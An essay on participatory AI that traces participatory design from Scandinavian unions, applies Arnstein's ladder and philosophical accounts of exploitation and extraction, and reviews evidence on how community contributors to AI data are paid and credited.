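# Participatory AI and extractive community engagement: compensation, recognition and authorship for stakeholders

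## What it means to take part in building an AI system

Participatory AI is the practice of involving stakeholders in the design, development, evaluation or governance of an AI system. A stakeholder is anyone who builds the system, uses it or lives with its effects, but "participatory" usually refers to involving people outside the organisation building it, such as patients, tenants, benefit claimants or speakers of a language that translation software handles badly. An organiser, such as a university, company or public agency, invites some of these people to contribute time, knowledge, data or judgement, and those who accept become participants.

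Organisers invite participation for different reasons. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish the instrumental motive, that participation should produce a better outcome, from the normative conviction that affected people ought to have a say. A better outcome can mean a system that fits people's needs, but it can also mean more profit or more legitimacy for the designers.

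### The stages of an AI project

What a participant can change depends a good deal on when she joins. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which many governments use as a common vocabulary, divides the life of an AI system into phases, starting with planning and design, then collecting data, then building or adapting models. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

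The first step in building an AI system is deciding what problem it will address and whether that problem calls for AI at all. A participant who is present for that decision can redirect the project or stop it. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe two tuberculosis workshops that some of them helped run in Mumbai. There, health officials, non-profits, industry experts and researchers quickly identified needs throughout tuberculosis care, many of which the AI researchers would not have considered on their own.

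The next stage is preparing the data. Developers need examples and often labels for them, such as "dog" for a photograph or "abusive" for a comment. Participants who supply examples, label them or check other people's labels are data workers. Participants can also help set the terms for using the data. Many people can take part at this stage. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a project by Nekoto and colleagues that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training in the field.

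In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on a measure that the developers have chosen. Participants can help choose that measure, the facts about a person that the model may take into account, or the score at which it raises an alarm. They can also state preferences for the model to imitate. Bondi and colleagues cite a food-rescue programme in which researchers asked people which food pantry should receive a donation, modelled their answers, and then used simulated voters to decide later cases without asking anyone again. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that training a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that other products use, can cost more than a billion dollars, and that no community process can overcome barriers of that size. They focus instead on the systems that people build on top of these models.

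When a system is evaluated to see whether it works, participants can try it out and report faults, but they can also say what "works" means. PRISM, an initiative listed in *The urban right to AI* (2026), surveyed people in many countries about how AI models should behave and documented disagreement across cultures about the criteria.

After deployment, participants can sit on oversight boards, lodge complaints, contest decisions or hold a right to pause the system, but few do. In *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, Marine Collins Ragnet reports from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines that even highly participatory processes often dissolve at launch, and that control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Her team is trying an alternative in Malawi,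 where community councils are to oversee the data practices, model updates and deployment of a voice-based system for reporting crises. She describes such work as experimental and at an early stage.

### Participatory design before AI

Participatory design methods came out of a labour dispute over computers in the workplace. In the early 1970s, computer professionals in Norway began working with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members a say in how employers introduced computers. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace the field to this collaboration. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with union leaders and members on a national agreement that set out unions' rights to take part in decisions about new workplace technology.

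A Swedish successor, DEMOS, ran from 1975 to 1980. Union members at a locomotive repair shop disliked a computerised planning system, at first because of the time it allotted to each task. After working with the researchers, they concluded that the underlying problem was the system's assumptions that management could remove the skill from the work and that only management should do the planning. The union ran its own investigation, found problems in how the shop organised materials and jobs, and took the results into bargaining.

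UTOPIA (1981–1986) tried to design the technology itself. About fifteen people, including computer scientists and graphic workers, developed tools for newspaper page make-up and image processing with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union. Interviews and written specifications worked poorly because much of what a skilled worker knows is hard to put into words. Joint visits, mock-ups and role play worked better. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) reports mixed results. The project published requirements in 1983 that workers used in collective bargaining, and its researchers considered it a success as a single demonstration. Their larger hope, a new Scandinavian model of technological development, was not realized for lack of trade-union cooperation.

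Labour agreements guaranteed these participants significant control over the outcome, as Kuhn and Winograd stress, so they did not depend on the organiser's goodwill. Sweden passed a Codetermination Act in 1976, and a tax on employers paid for the research centre that housed DEMOS and UTOPIA. By the mid-1990s large software companies had accepted that designing with users was wise, and techniques such as mock-ups and role play had spread well beyond Scandinavia, often to places where no agreement gave users any control.

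Participatory AI also has roots in international development. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines AI's "participatory turn" alongside the history of participatory development and its colonial legacy. Development agencies also asked local people to take part, sometimes to overcome their resistance to a plan that had already been drawn up.

### Arnstein's ladder

The usual standard for judging participants' power comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) draws on three federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, which Arnstein had advised on citizen participation. She defines citizen participation as citizen power, a redistribution that lets people excluded from politics and the economy help to set goals, allocate money and run programmes.

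Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. In manipulation, officials seat people on committees to educate them or engineer their support. In therapy, they treat people's powerlessness as a condition to cure. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein calls tokenism. People receive information, give their views and may even get a few seats on a board, but others make the decisions. The top three rungs give citizens real and increasing power. In partnership they negotiate a share of the decisions, under delegated power they have the dominant say over a plan, and under citizen control they manage the programme outright.

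In one of her cases, officials at a meeting in New Haven demonstrated "participation in planning" by asking for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents rewrote the participation section of the city's application for funds and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee. They also secured a subcontract of more than $20,000 a month, which their organisation used to hire its own staff and pay citizen leaders $7 a meeting. The city agency could not submit a plan to the council until it had negotiated any differences with the residents.

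Arnstein thought partnership worked best when a citizens' group could pay its leaders for their time, and she reported that residents of some heavily surveyed neighbourhoods had begun to demand a fee for research interviews. One woman complained that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while "my washing doesn't get done that day". But officials, she observed, can hire poor people at any of the ladder's eight rungs, either to use their skills or to buy them off, so a wage does not by itself move anyone up the ladder.

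She knew her ladder was a simplification. The real world might have 150 rungs, she wrote, and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. Delgado and colleagues use a similar scale, from consulting people to letting them own the process, and say that ownership need not be the right goal for every project. Such scales are still useful for asking what an organiser has actually handed over.

### Work, consultation and justice

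Some people contribute to AI without being invited to, so they have no obvious place on a ladder of invited citizens. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) therefore widen the idea of participation to three forms in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*.

Participation as work is the labour that makes a system function. Sloane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of images on which much of modern image recognition relies. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, software gathered them from the open web, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled them. All these people take part in every product built on a model trained with ImageNet. Sloane and colleagues write that such work often happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

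Participation as consultation happens in short episodes, such as a workshop, a design sprint or a round of meetings. A recent example in AI is the screening tool that a Pennsylvania county uses to score reports of child neglect and abuse. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined 22 documents about the tool. One describes community engagement as a priority throughout and mentions six project-specific meetings, but the families whose data the tool processes appear as participants in none of the 22 documents. The "community" in the documents consisted largely of service providers.

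Participation as justice means lasting partnerships that rest on mutual benefit and reciprocity. One of the paper's examples is a residents' association at Atlantic Towers, a housing complex in Brooklyn, whose members fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the doors. The example fits the definition poorly, because the tenants took part by refusing the system and were not in a long-term partnership with anyone.

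The three forms are also not quite parallel. Work and consultation describe what people do, whereas justice is a judgement on the terms, so labelling could be done on just terms and a ten-year partnership could be unjust. The scheme is useful because it includes both data workers and workshop guests, so the same questions about consent, pay and influence apply to both. It also lets Sloane and colleagues name the risk of "participation-washing", in which an organiser simply uses people's labour and calls it participation.

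### What organisers do in practice

The most detailed count, now dated, comes from a 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues. They examined 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80 projects. In 8 they helped shape the system's scope and purpose, and in 8 they had some input into the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. Project leads chose the participants in 74 projects. Most projects asked for preferences or values, usually once, and only 3 kept community stakeholders involved throughout.

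In no project could participants rule out AI. That zero is partly an artefact, since the reviewers were looking for AI projects and a community that had said no at the outset would seldom have produced a paper to find. (A later summary by two of the reviewers, Yang and Delgado (2024), puts the figure at 5 per cent; the paper itself has none.)

The interviews help explain the pattern. Researchers wanted to give participants more control than deadlines, funders and managers allowed, and several defended limited participation as better than none. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of involvement. Many teams also relied on stand-ins, asking teachers to speak for children or employees to speak for their own demographic group.

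Collins Ragnet's article for the OECD site opens by citing "a recent review of 80 participatory AI initiatives", which found that the initiatives mostly consulted communities on narrow implementation details. The number and the finding match Delgado and colleagues' review, so this is almost certainly the same review and should count as one piece of evidence. The review is no longer very recent, and it covers published computing research, which leaves out much of what companies do but don't write up.

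*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines commercial practice through a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten follow-up interviews. It compares the answers with 56 guidance documents from public, intergovernmental and civil-society bodies, which recommend involving stakeholders partly to rebalance decision power. Companies involved stakeholders for other reasons, chiefly customer value and legal compliance.

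*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents a public atlas of 131 participatory AI initiatives. Mushkani classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only 6 as public consultation. This does not show that practice has become more participatory since 2023, because the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions. That rule excluded much of the weaker practice that Delgado and colleagues counted. Mushkani also warns that the atlas is not a census, since he and his sources searched mainly in English and German, and projects with good websites are easier to find.

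The distribution across stages is more informative. A project can appear in several rows.

| Stage at which people took part | Records, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participants were rarely involved in work on the model itself in either collection, despite the collections' quite different entry rules. They could help choose the problem in a tenth of the 2023 papers and about two-thirds of the atlas records, but the entry rules could account for much of that gap.

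Taking part in a stage of development is weak evidence of influence over the system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) examines a group of projects that used generative AI to help citizens design urban spaces. People took part from framing the problem through to evaluation and revision, but the public records provide no way to trace a piece of feedback to a specific change in the system. The records also set out no lasting terms of compensation for later reuse of what participants made.

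### The PACT framework

*Envisioning Communities*, by Bondi and colleagues, offers a framework for involving communities better, called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). It is based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges a policy by what it leaves people able to do and be rather than by its total benefit. A total can hide harm to a minority, as when a majority votes for a factory whose pollution harms only the families beside it. PACT therefore has the affected community decide what counts as good, through deliberation that gives particular weight to its most vulnerable members.

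The framework consists mainly of questions for researchers to keep asking. How did the team identify the affected communities, and who represents them? How will the work continue, and how would the partnership end? What compensation do people receive, and how does it show respect for them as partners? Bondi and colleagues worded the questions so that nobody can answer them with yes or no, because they feared that a checklist would make approval too easy to get. They also demand that community representatives have the power to end the project, which would sit high on Arnstein's ladder.

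Bondi and colleagues write that community interactions may become exploitative "if not done with intention, compensation, or long-term interactions". They don't specify whether a project needs all three or whether one can make up for the lack of another, and "intention" could mean anything from careful planning to good motives. They offer no data for the claim and cite Sloane and colleagues, whose paper is an argument with illustrations and contains no study of participants. They also insist that people must receive some compensation, "whether monetarily or otherwise", but give no rate and no test of adequacy.

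Their other claim is that collaborators who have significantly influenced a project's design or implementation ought to be coauthors "or otherwise acknowledged" in publications, presentations and media coverage. This could mean anything from authorship to a line of thanks on the last slide, and it leaves the organiser to judge what influence was significant. A tenant who persuades a team to drop a feature has shaped the design as surely as the programmer who deletes the code, but the rule doesn't settle whether she should be listed as an author or only thanked in the acknowledgements.

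## When taking part is exploitation, and when it is extraction

Bondi and colleagues fear that participatory projects may exploit the people who take part in them, but judging whether a project does so requires a definition of exploitation. Philosophers have long debated the definition, mostly with factory wages and sweatshops in mind. They usually start, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) does, from the idea that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. Most add that the exploiter must gain something. Insulting medical students is abuse rather than exploitation because nobody gains from it, but working medical interns long hours for low pay may be exploitation because hospitals or patients gain.

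Exploitation can leave its victim better off. Suppose a hiker has lost her way in a desert and will die of thirst unless she pays a passing trader $1,000 for some water. She is right to pay, since the water saves her life, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage of her. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation. It is the kind that matters most for participatory AI, because people can normally decline a workshop invitation, and those who accept expect to benefit.

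### A workshop in numbers

Suppose a company pays a participant to advise it at an afternoon workshop on a system it is building. Taking part costs her 5, counting lost earnings, travel and effort. Her advice is worth 100 to the company, which pays her 8, so she gains 3 and the company gains 92. She agrees to this, and both prefer it to no workshop, as they would at any payment between 5 and 100.

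Whether the company has treated her unfairly depends on what a fair payment would have been. If it was 30, she should have gained 25, and the company has kept 22 that should have gone to her. She is still better off than if the company had never called, but worse off than if it had paid her fairly. An exchange can therefore be exploitative even when both sides consent to it and benefit from it.

One candidate for the fair payment is 52.5, which splits the total gain of 95 equally. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the payment that maximises the product of the two gains, gives the same figure if both gains are counted only in money. But it takes each side's starting position as given. If the participant has no other work that afternoon, so that her cost falls from 5 to 1, the payment falls to 50.5 because she has fewer options. Equal division also gives the wrong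 answer for the hiker. If she values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9 per cent of the gain from buying the water, which would make her the exploiter. So a split of 92 to 3 is a reason to suspect exploitation, but doesn't prove it.

### Price, need and power

On Alan Wertheimer's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the fair price is the one the parties would reach in a competitive market if both knew what they were trading and neither was under undue pressure. Suppose several companies wanted the same participant's advice. If they would bid the payment up to 30, a company that pays her 8 exploits her, because it profits from being the only bidder or from her ignorance of what her advice is worth. If equally useful participants are so plentiful that the bidding would stop at 8, a company that pays 8 exploits nobody, even though it gains 92.

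Many people will find that last verdict too lenient. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, imagines a society in which women raise babies for pay. Women are so abundant that they work long hours, while men are scarce, work little and earn high salaries. Nothing obstructs competition, yet the men seem to exploit the women. The condition about knowledge is also hard to apply, because people may fairly profit from knowing things that others don't, as universities do. A company therefore need not tell participants everything it knows, but it must not mislead them.

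Ruth Sample bases her account of exploitation on respect for a person's value, which she thinks is missing when someone meets a person in need and sees only a chance to profit. She considers an exchange fair when it leaves people able to meet their basic needs, so the same payment of 8 could be acceptable for a dentist and exploitative for a woman who can't pay her rent. Sample also considers it disrespectful to profit from past injustice, which would cover a company that gets knowledge cheaply from a community that colonial rule left poor.

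Her account is hard to turn into a rate of pay. Nobody thinks an afternoon's advice should pay a year's rent, but it is unclear how much it should pay, just as it is unclear how much a customer buying one apple should contribute to the stallholder's living. Rich people can also treat each other unfairly, for instance when one buys another's yacht for far too little. Need seems to affect how serious exploitation is more than whether it has occurred.

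For Vrousalis, exploitation is wrong because A benefits from dominating B, which means that A's power over B becomes her reason for doing what A wants. In his central case, A finds B in a pit and could easily get her out, but will do so only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Suppose a benefits office invites claimants to test its new fraud-detection software, and they come because they fear losing their benefits. On this account, the office exploits them however well it pays. A university that underpaid a well-off accountant for the same work would not be exploiting him, because it has no such power over him. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that profiting from people's weaknesses is wrong only if the terms are also unfair. A sandwich seller profits from her customers' hunger, but nobody objects if she charges an ordinary price.

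Ordinary usage favours combining these ideas. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to read short stories about people buying and selling mugs and rate how exploitative each was from 0 to 100. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Disrespectful attitudes mattered much less. Judgements were more severe when the power came from an injustice. A survey can't establish what is wrong with exploitation, and selling mugs is very different from sharing medical records. Still, the results support a two-part definition in which an organiser exploits participants when it uses its stronger position to take an unfairly large share of the gain from their contribution.

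Benjamin Ferguson, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, holds that an exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that his gains wrong the other person. This partly explains what the "intention" that Bondi and colleagues ask for could mean. A researcher who means well but never asks what the participants' data will earn, or for whom, may be negligent, and so may still exploit them.

Some writers see exploitation as a property of the whole system. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account, in which social processes transfer the energies of one group to another, to AI evaluation. Academic laboratories work to improve scores on public tests but mostly lack the means to turn the gains into widely used products. *Decolonial AI* (2020) describes institutions and industries that take unfair advantage of already marginalised people, such as data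 workers who label images in places with few labour laws. On these accounts, a fair workshop could still contribute to an exploitative industry. A single organiser can change its own terms but not the industry's, so the terms it offers participants are more practical to examine.

### What extraction adds

An engagement is extractive when it takes knowledge, data or labour from a community without giving it a fair return or a continuing say over how they are used. A project that provides one of these but not the other is extractive to a lesser degree. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, describe this happening in AI when communities lose control over how others use and share their data after training, get no credit for their contributions, or receive too little for their knowledge. Sloane and colleagues connect extraction with scale. Technology companies hope to sell a product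 in new markets without a matching rise in costs, so revenue can keep growing long after the people who helped at the start have stopped being involved.

Unlike exploitation, extraction can wrong people who were never part of a bargain as well as those who were. Suppose a company records fifty speakers of a small language. It tells them exactly what it will build and pays them well, and rival companies are bidding for their time. The company has not exploited the fifty, but this is still extraction, because the language's other ten thousand speakers get nothing and none of the speakers, including the fifty, has any say over what the company does with the recordings.

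Exploitation can also happen without extraction. A village cooperative owns its recordings, decides who may use them and spends the licence fees on the school. It also employs transcribers from the village, who have no other work in the dry season, at a fraction of what they could earn if anyone else were hiring. The village keeps its data and the income from it, so there is no extraction, but the cooperative exploits its transcribers. A higher wage would fix this, but it would not help the ten thousand speakers in the other case.

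### Tokenism and epistemic exploitation

Tokenism, the middle of Arnstein's ladder, means that participants lack influence. Radi (2022), in *Epistemic extortion, between epistemic obligation and political duty*, describes it as a tactic in which an institution takes in the minimum number of minority members needed to look progressive and changes nothing else. The institution may pay a token adviser well, in which case her complaint is about influence rather than money. A participant whom a company exploits may have had a great deal of influence, which may be why her advice was so valuable.

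Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, describes a different wrong, in which privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. The work is unpaid, emotionally taxing and seldom recognised as work. In one of her examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her to stop. Amina's white companion, Ben, asks why she was so rude. Berenstain calls Amina's position a double bind, because explaining is tiring and declining risks confirming the stereotype of the angry Black woman. Berenstain holds that the demand is exploitative even when the listener learns from the answer and behaves better, because the person explaining has still used time and energy that she could have put to better use.

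Someone who freely chooses to teach is not in this position, as Berenstain says. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, argues that the wrong lies in losing the right to leave the conversation. A paid, voluntary workshop therefore doesn't meet the definition as a whole, but part of it may. For example, a company may pay a wheelchair user to test a navigation app, and she may spend half the session explaining to sceptical engineers why a route with "only two steps" is useless. The fee covers only the testing, but if she refuses to explain, she looks difficult and the app gets worse.

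Radi describes a harder situation, which he calls epistemic extortion. An institution asks trans activists and scholars to help with a project that will affect trans people and will go ahead whether they help or not. It may be a survey with badly wrong questions, or one that could expose people's identities. If they refuse, their community lives with the bad version. If they help and succeed, they will usually have worked as outside collaborators without a contract, and the institution's staff are likely to get the salary and prestige. Officials can't remove this dilemma by being considerate, because the pressure comes from the project itself.

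### The argument that participation exploits people

The critics' argument, put in steps, runs as follows.

1. The organiser gains from what participants contribute.
2. Participants receive less than a fair share of that gain.
3. The organiser can get these terms because participants are in a weaker position: they have few alternatives, don't know what their contribution is worth, or depend on the organiser.
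4. To gain from people by using their weaker position to give them less than a fair share is to exploit them.
5. So the organiser exploits the participants.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are true of some projects and not others. An organiser that ignores everything it hears gains little from the advice, although it may gain a reputation for listening. What counts as a fair share depends on which theory is right, and on figures that organisers seldom volunteer. Vrousalis would reject the fourth premise's mention of fair shares, since he thinks that domination is enough for exploitation. A hospital consultant on an advisory panel may not be in a weaker position. The argument can therefore show that particular projects are exploitative, but not that participation is inherently exploitative.

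### Does agreement make it fair?

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that valid consent removes the wrong of unfair terms. He once had an old smartwatch that would have fetched about $75 online. He considered selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. Because he owned the watch, he could permissibly sell it at either price or give it away. The same applies to labour. If a participant may volunteer for nothing, and may also work for a fair fee, it is hard to see how she could be wronged by accepting a fee in between.

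A gift differs from a bad deal in that the giver doesn't want more, whereas the participant who accepted 8 would gladly have taken 30. Ferguson replies that the buyer often can't know whether the seller wants more, so whether he wrongs her would depend on a wish he can't detect. This reply is weaker for workshops than for watch sales, because a company that advertises a fee can safely assume that the people who answer would like a larger one.

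Ferguson's defence also applies only when consent is valid. He says deceit can invalidate consent if the participant would have refused had she known the truth. For example, a company has no valid agreement if it says it is collecting photographs for a museum project and then trains a commercial model on them. He says pressure can also invalidate consent when it stops people from thinking properly, as a demand to sign on the spot might.

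The third is coercion, which for Ferguson means getting someone to agree by threatening to do something impermissible. A company is normally free to walk away from a workshop, so its offer is not coercive. But a public agency may have a duty to consult claimants before it automates decisions about their benefits. If it offers them 8 and says it will otherwise go ahead without them, it is threatening to neglect that duty, so by Ferguson's test their agreement is not valid.

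Vrousalis rejects the objection altogether. He imagines Charlotte, who loves the indifferent Werther and gives him everything she owns. Werther accepts it all and does nothing to discourage her. She acts freely and knows what she is doing, but Vrousalis argues that Werther still exploits her. The example is persuasive, although some readers will feel that Werther is only callous. Either way, participants can consent only for themselves. Ferguson's argument concerns the wrong done to the person who accepts the terms, and he allows that harm to others can still make a transaction wrong. His argument works best for an informed participant who has other options and does not depend on the organiser. Many of the people whom organisers of participatory AI most want to hear from do not fit that description.

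### Nobody is worse off

If the company in the invented workshop had left the participant alone, neither side would have gained anything. Instead she gained 3, which raises the question of how paying her too little could be morally worse than ignoring her. Wertheimer formulated the nonworseness claim but did not accept it. According to this claim, if one party has a right not to deal with the other at all, and both agree to a deal that benefits them both and harms nobody else, the deal can't be morally worse than no deal.

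Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the claim conflates how good an outcome is with whether someone acted rightly. In his example, an employer pays a worker too little to live on, although she could easily pay more, and the job is still the worker's best option. The world may well be better with the job in it, but the worker's benefit doesn't answer the complaint that the employer acted unfairly. By the same reasoning, someone could argue that coercion is harmless so long as everybody gains.

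Faraci also thinks outsiders may have good reason not to interfere in such a bargain, even though the employer is in the wrong. A university ethics board that banned badly paid workshops might leave participants with 0 instead of 3. When the organiser's gain is large, the board could require higher pay instead. If it required a payment of 40, the company would still gain 60 and would probably go ahead, unless it could find people elsewhere for 8.

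If underpaying people is no worse than ignoring them, that may also be because ignoring them is worse than it seemed. This is plausible when an organisation's system will govern people's housing or medical care.

In participatory AI, the claim that participants benefit often wrongly compares taking part with being left alone, when in Radi's cases the institution was never going to leave anyone alone. Suppose a badly designed system would leave a participant 20 worse off, and she could prevent the whole loss by giving advice that takes effort worth 5 to her. She will give the advice unpaid, since losing 5 is better than losing 20, so the power to impose a bad system lets the organiser pay less for help in fixing it. The organiser can truthfully say that the participant gained 15 by taking part. But the project as a whole leaves her 5 worse off, because she would have lost nothing if the organiser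 had never proposed the system.

### One contribution among a thousand

A large model may draw on so many people that losing any one of them would make no noticeable difference. The organiser can also argue, then, that a participant who added almost none of the value has little claim to a share of it.

An old definition in economics supports the defence. An employer exploits a worker, by this definition, only if it pays her less than her marginal product, the amount output would fall if she left. Suppose a thousand people label data, their combined work is worth 100,000, and the company pays each of them 8. A sensible company keeps recruiting until one more person would add no more than she costs, so suppose also that the value would fall by 8 if any one person left. Everyone then receives her marginal product, and by this definition no one is exploited. Yet the company pays out 8,000 and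 keeps 92,000, and it would lose the whole 100,000 if all thousand left together.

Neither the marginal product nor the average product is simply the fair wage. The marginal product is an odd measure of what each person deserves because it falls as more people join, so a participant would earn less for the same work. The average product, here 100 a head, gives equal pay for equal work, but it ignores both how carefully each person labels and what the company contributed, such as engineers and computing power.

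A group can make claims that its members can't make individually. Dalal and colleagues draw on the idea of data leverage, from work by Vincent and colleagues. People who supply data can reduce it, withhold it or send it elsewhere, which gives a company that depends on the data reason to bargain. Dalal and colleagues suggest that researchers explain this power to contributors, and that a company ask itself how much it would pay them not to use it. A group's leverage depends on how easily the company can replace it. The few speakers of a small language may be the only source of the data a company needs, whereas a thousand people labelling photographs of dogs can be replaced quickly even if they all withdraw together. The defence is therefore weak against a language community, though it remains fairly strong against a single dog-labeller.

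### Thuy and the promised benefits

Dalal and colleagues invented the case of Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam, drawing on their own work as AI researchers. A technology company invites her and others to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural artefacts. It will use the labels to train and test a text-to-image model. Thuy is excited about improving how the world's media depict Vietnam. The company pays once and has not looked into giving participants any ownership or control of the data or the model.

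It is hard to say whether the company exploits Thuy. The case does not give the size of the payment or describe her needs, and since she is keen to take part, nothing suggests that the company dominates her. The charge of extraction is easier to support, because her knowledge goes into a commercial product and, after the first payment, she has no share in the proceeds and no say in what happens to that knowledge. What her community gets back therefore depends on whether the improved model helps them.

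That improvement is uncertain, because researchers don't fully understand how to turn what a community tells them into better pictures. If the model improves, the first promised benefit is that Vietnamese people can use it to make accurate images of their own culture, for personal projects or teaching. But the company may charge for access, in which case it would be selling Thuy's neighbours an improvement it could not have made without people like her. Those who can afford the fee still need a reliable internet connection and an interface they can use.

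The other promise is that the model will benefit people who never use it. An advertising agency might use it to make a campaign that shows Vietnamese life accurately to millions of people and changes their attitudes. Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who have found that visibility does not by itself improve a group's material circumstances. Commercial incentives determine which images the media produce, and visibility helps only if social, political and economic conditions, which an organiser can't promise, allow people to turn it into power.

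The improvement could also do damage. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese advisers may decide the model can do their job, so they would lose income because of Thuy's work without having agreed to it. Others could use more convincing images for impersonation, misinformation or violent and sexual content. The company could limit such misuse through licences or restricted access, but those measures may reduce its profits, and Thuy's community would have to rely on the company to adopt them anyway.

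The case is hypothetical, so it can show how benefits might fail to arrive but not how often that happens. Dalal and colleagues do give one real example of people weighing a better likeness against its dangers. Queer scholars noticed that voice-cloning software was worse at imitating gay speakers. They decided not to develop an improved version because others might use it to surveil or mock gay people.

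## How unfair terms arise in participatory projects

Unfair terms often begin with how an organiser finds its participants. A team that needs English sentences labelled can post the job on an online marketplace such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. It has to name a price, and workers who dislike it can pick another task. A team that needs the same work in Tamasheq, a Tuareg language of the Sahara and Sahel, will probably find too few speakers registered on these sites.

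*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) describes how researchers turn to people they know, or to online communities whose members build data and software for their own languages. Lack of money is another reason they do this, since collecting such data is expensive and funders often regard the languages as less important.

Running a project through a community brings trust, and members can tell outsiders when a translated sentence sounds wrong. But it also lets the organiser recruit people without stating what the work pays. Someone who labels sentences for a company expects wages, while a member who does the same work to help her own community may feel awkward asking about pay.

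Online work platforms are a low standard of comparison for participatory projects. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, cite 2025 ratings by Fairwork, a project that assesses working conditions on these platforms. Of the 16 platforms Fairwork rated, only 4 paid workers at least the local minimum wage. Still, people who take jobs on these platforms know that they are working and are owed money.

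People can also be drawn into AI work through a community they have already joined. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people, including data workers, activists and researchers. One of them, called Sabrina in the paper, is a volunteer moderator on a platform, and developers use its content to train language models. Nobody offered her any terms for this use. She doesn't want her work to train AI, but the only way to stop it is to leave a community she cares about. She said many of her fellow moderators don't know about the training.

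### A survey of people who build language data

Between June and October 2024, Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed people working on medium- and low-resource languages, meaning those with limited digital text and few software tools. They circulated the questionnaire on social media, in mailing lists and Slack channels, and by direct email, and let respondents judge which languages qualified. They received 81 responses covering more than 70 languages, including Welsh, Setswana and several Arabic dialects. Of the respondents, 57 per cent reported academic projects, 12 per cent industry projects and 31 per cent both. Nearly half had created data and a third had annotated it, which usually means labelling it.

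More than 67 per cent of respondents said they had at least once not received proper credit for their work. Credit could mean payment for a long annotation job or a part in writing the paper about a dataset they had helped build.

The questionnaire also asked why people had joined the projects that failed to credit them, and how long the work had taken. Some had joined as members of a community. Others received a mention on a website or in a paper. Some junior researchers had heard that joining an online community was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Some respondents complained that organisers had offered them company merchandise for months of work. Among those who annotated data for periods ranging from a day to more than a month, 40 per cent reported negative experiences.

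Organisers can promise prestige without giving anything up, and junior researchers have little means of checking the promise. They find out what the line on their CV is worth only when they next apply for a job. Some respondents also reported that more prominent people who had contributed little or nothing to a paper had taken first authorship, and so received the prestige. Ousidhoum and colleagues' recommendations include discussing authorship before a project starts.

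The survey team acknowledges a risk of selection bias in these percentages and says its main aim was to give voice to people's concerns. People with a grievance had more reason to answer, and the respondents were engaged. Over 90 per cent gave their names or contact details, and 80 per cent asked for updates. The percentages could also understate poor treatment. A farmer who recorded sentences for a speech project is unlikely to read a computational linguistics mailing list, and organisers may have treated her worse than they treated the researchers who replied.

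The survey counted people, not projects, so the 67 per cent figure is not the share of projects that deny proper credit. Someone who has worked on ten projects has had ten chances to go uncredited "at least once". The figure also combines lack of payment with lack of authorship, which call for different remedies. The 40 per cent comes from questions about work that had gone without proper credit, so it probably leaves out people who annotated for just as long but were content with their terms. The survey also had no comparison group of people working on English, who might have similar complaints. It does show that these practices occur, and respondents encountered them in participatory projects started by small groups as well as by large technology companies.

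### Duty to a language or a people

Some respondents described a more personal kind of pressure, in which organisers suggested that the work would benefit speakers of the language and that this should be compensation enough. This appeal is hard to resist because the work may well benefit them. Among respondents who wanted to build language technology, 60 per cent were mainly interested in their own languages, while 38 per cent wanted to cover as many languages as possible. Someone who badly wants a working translation tool for her mother tongue will help to build it for less pay than an outsider would, and an organiser who knows this can offer her less.

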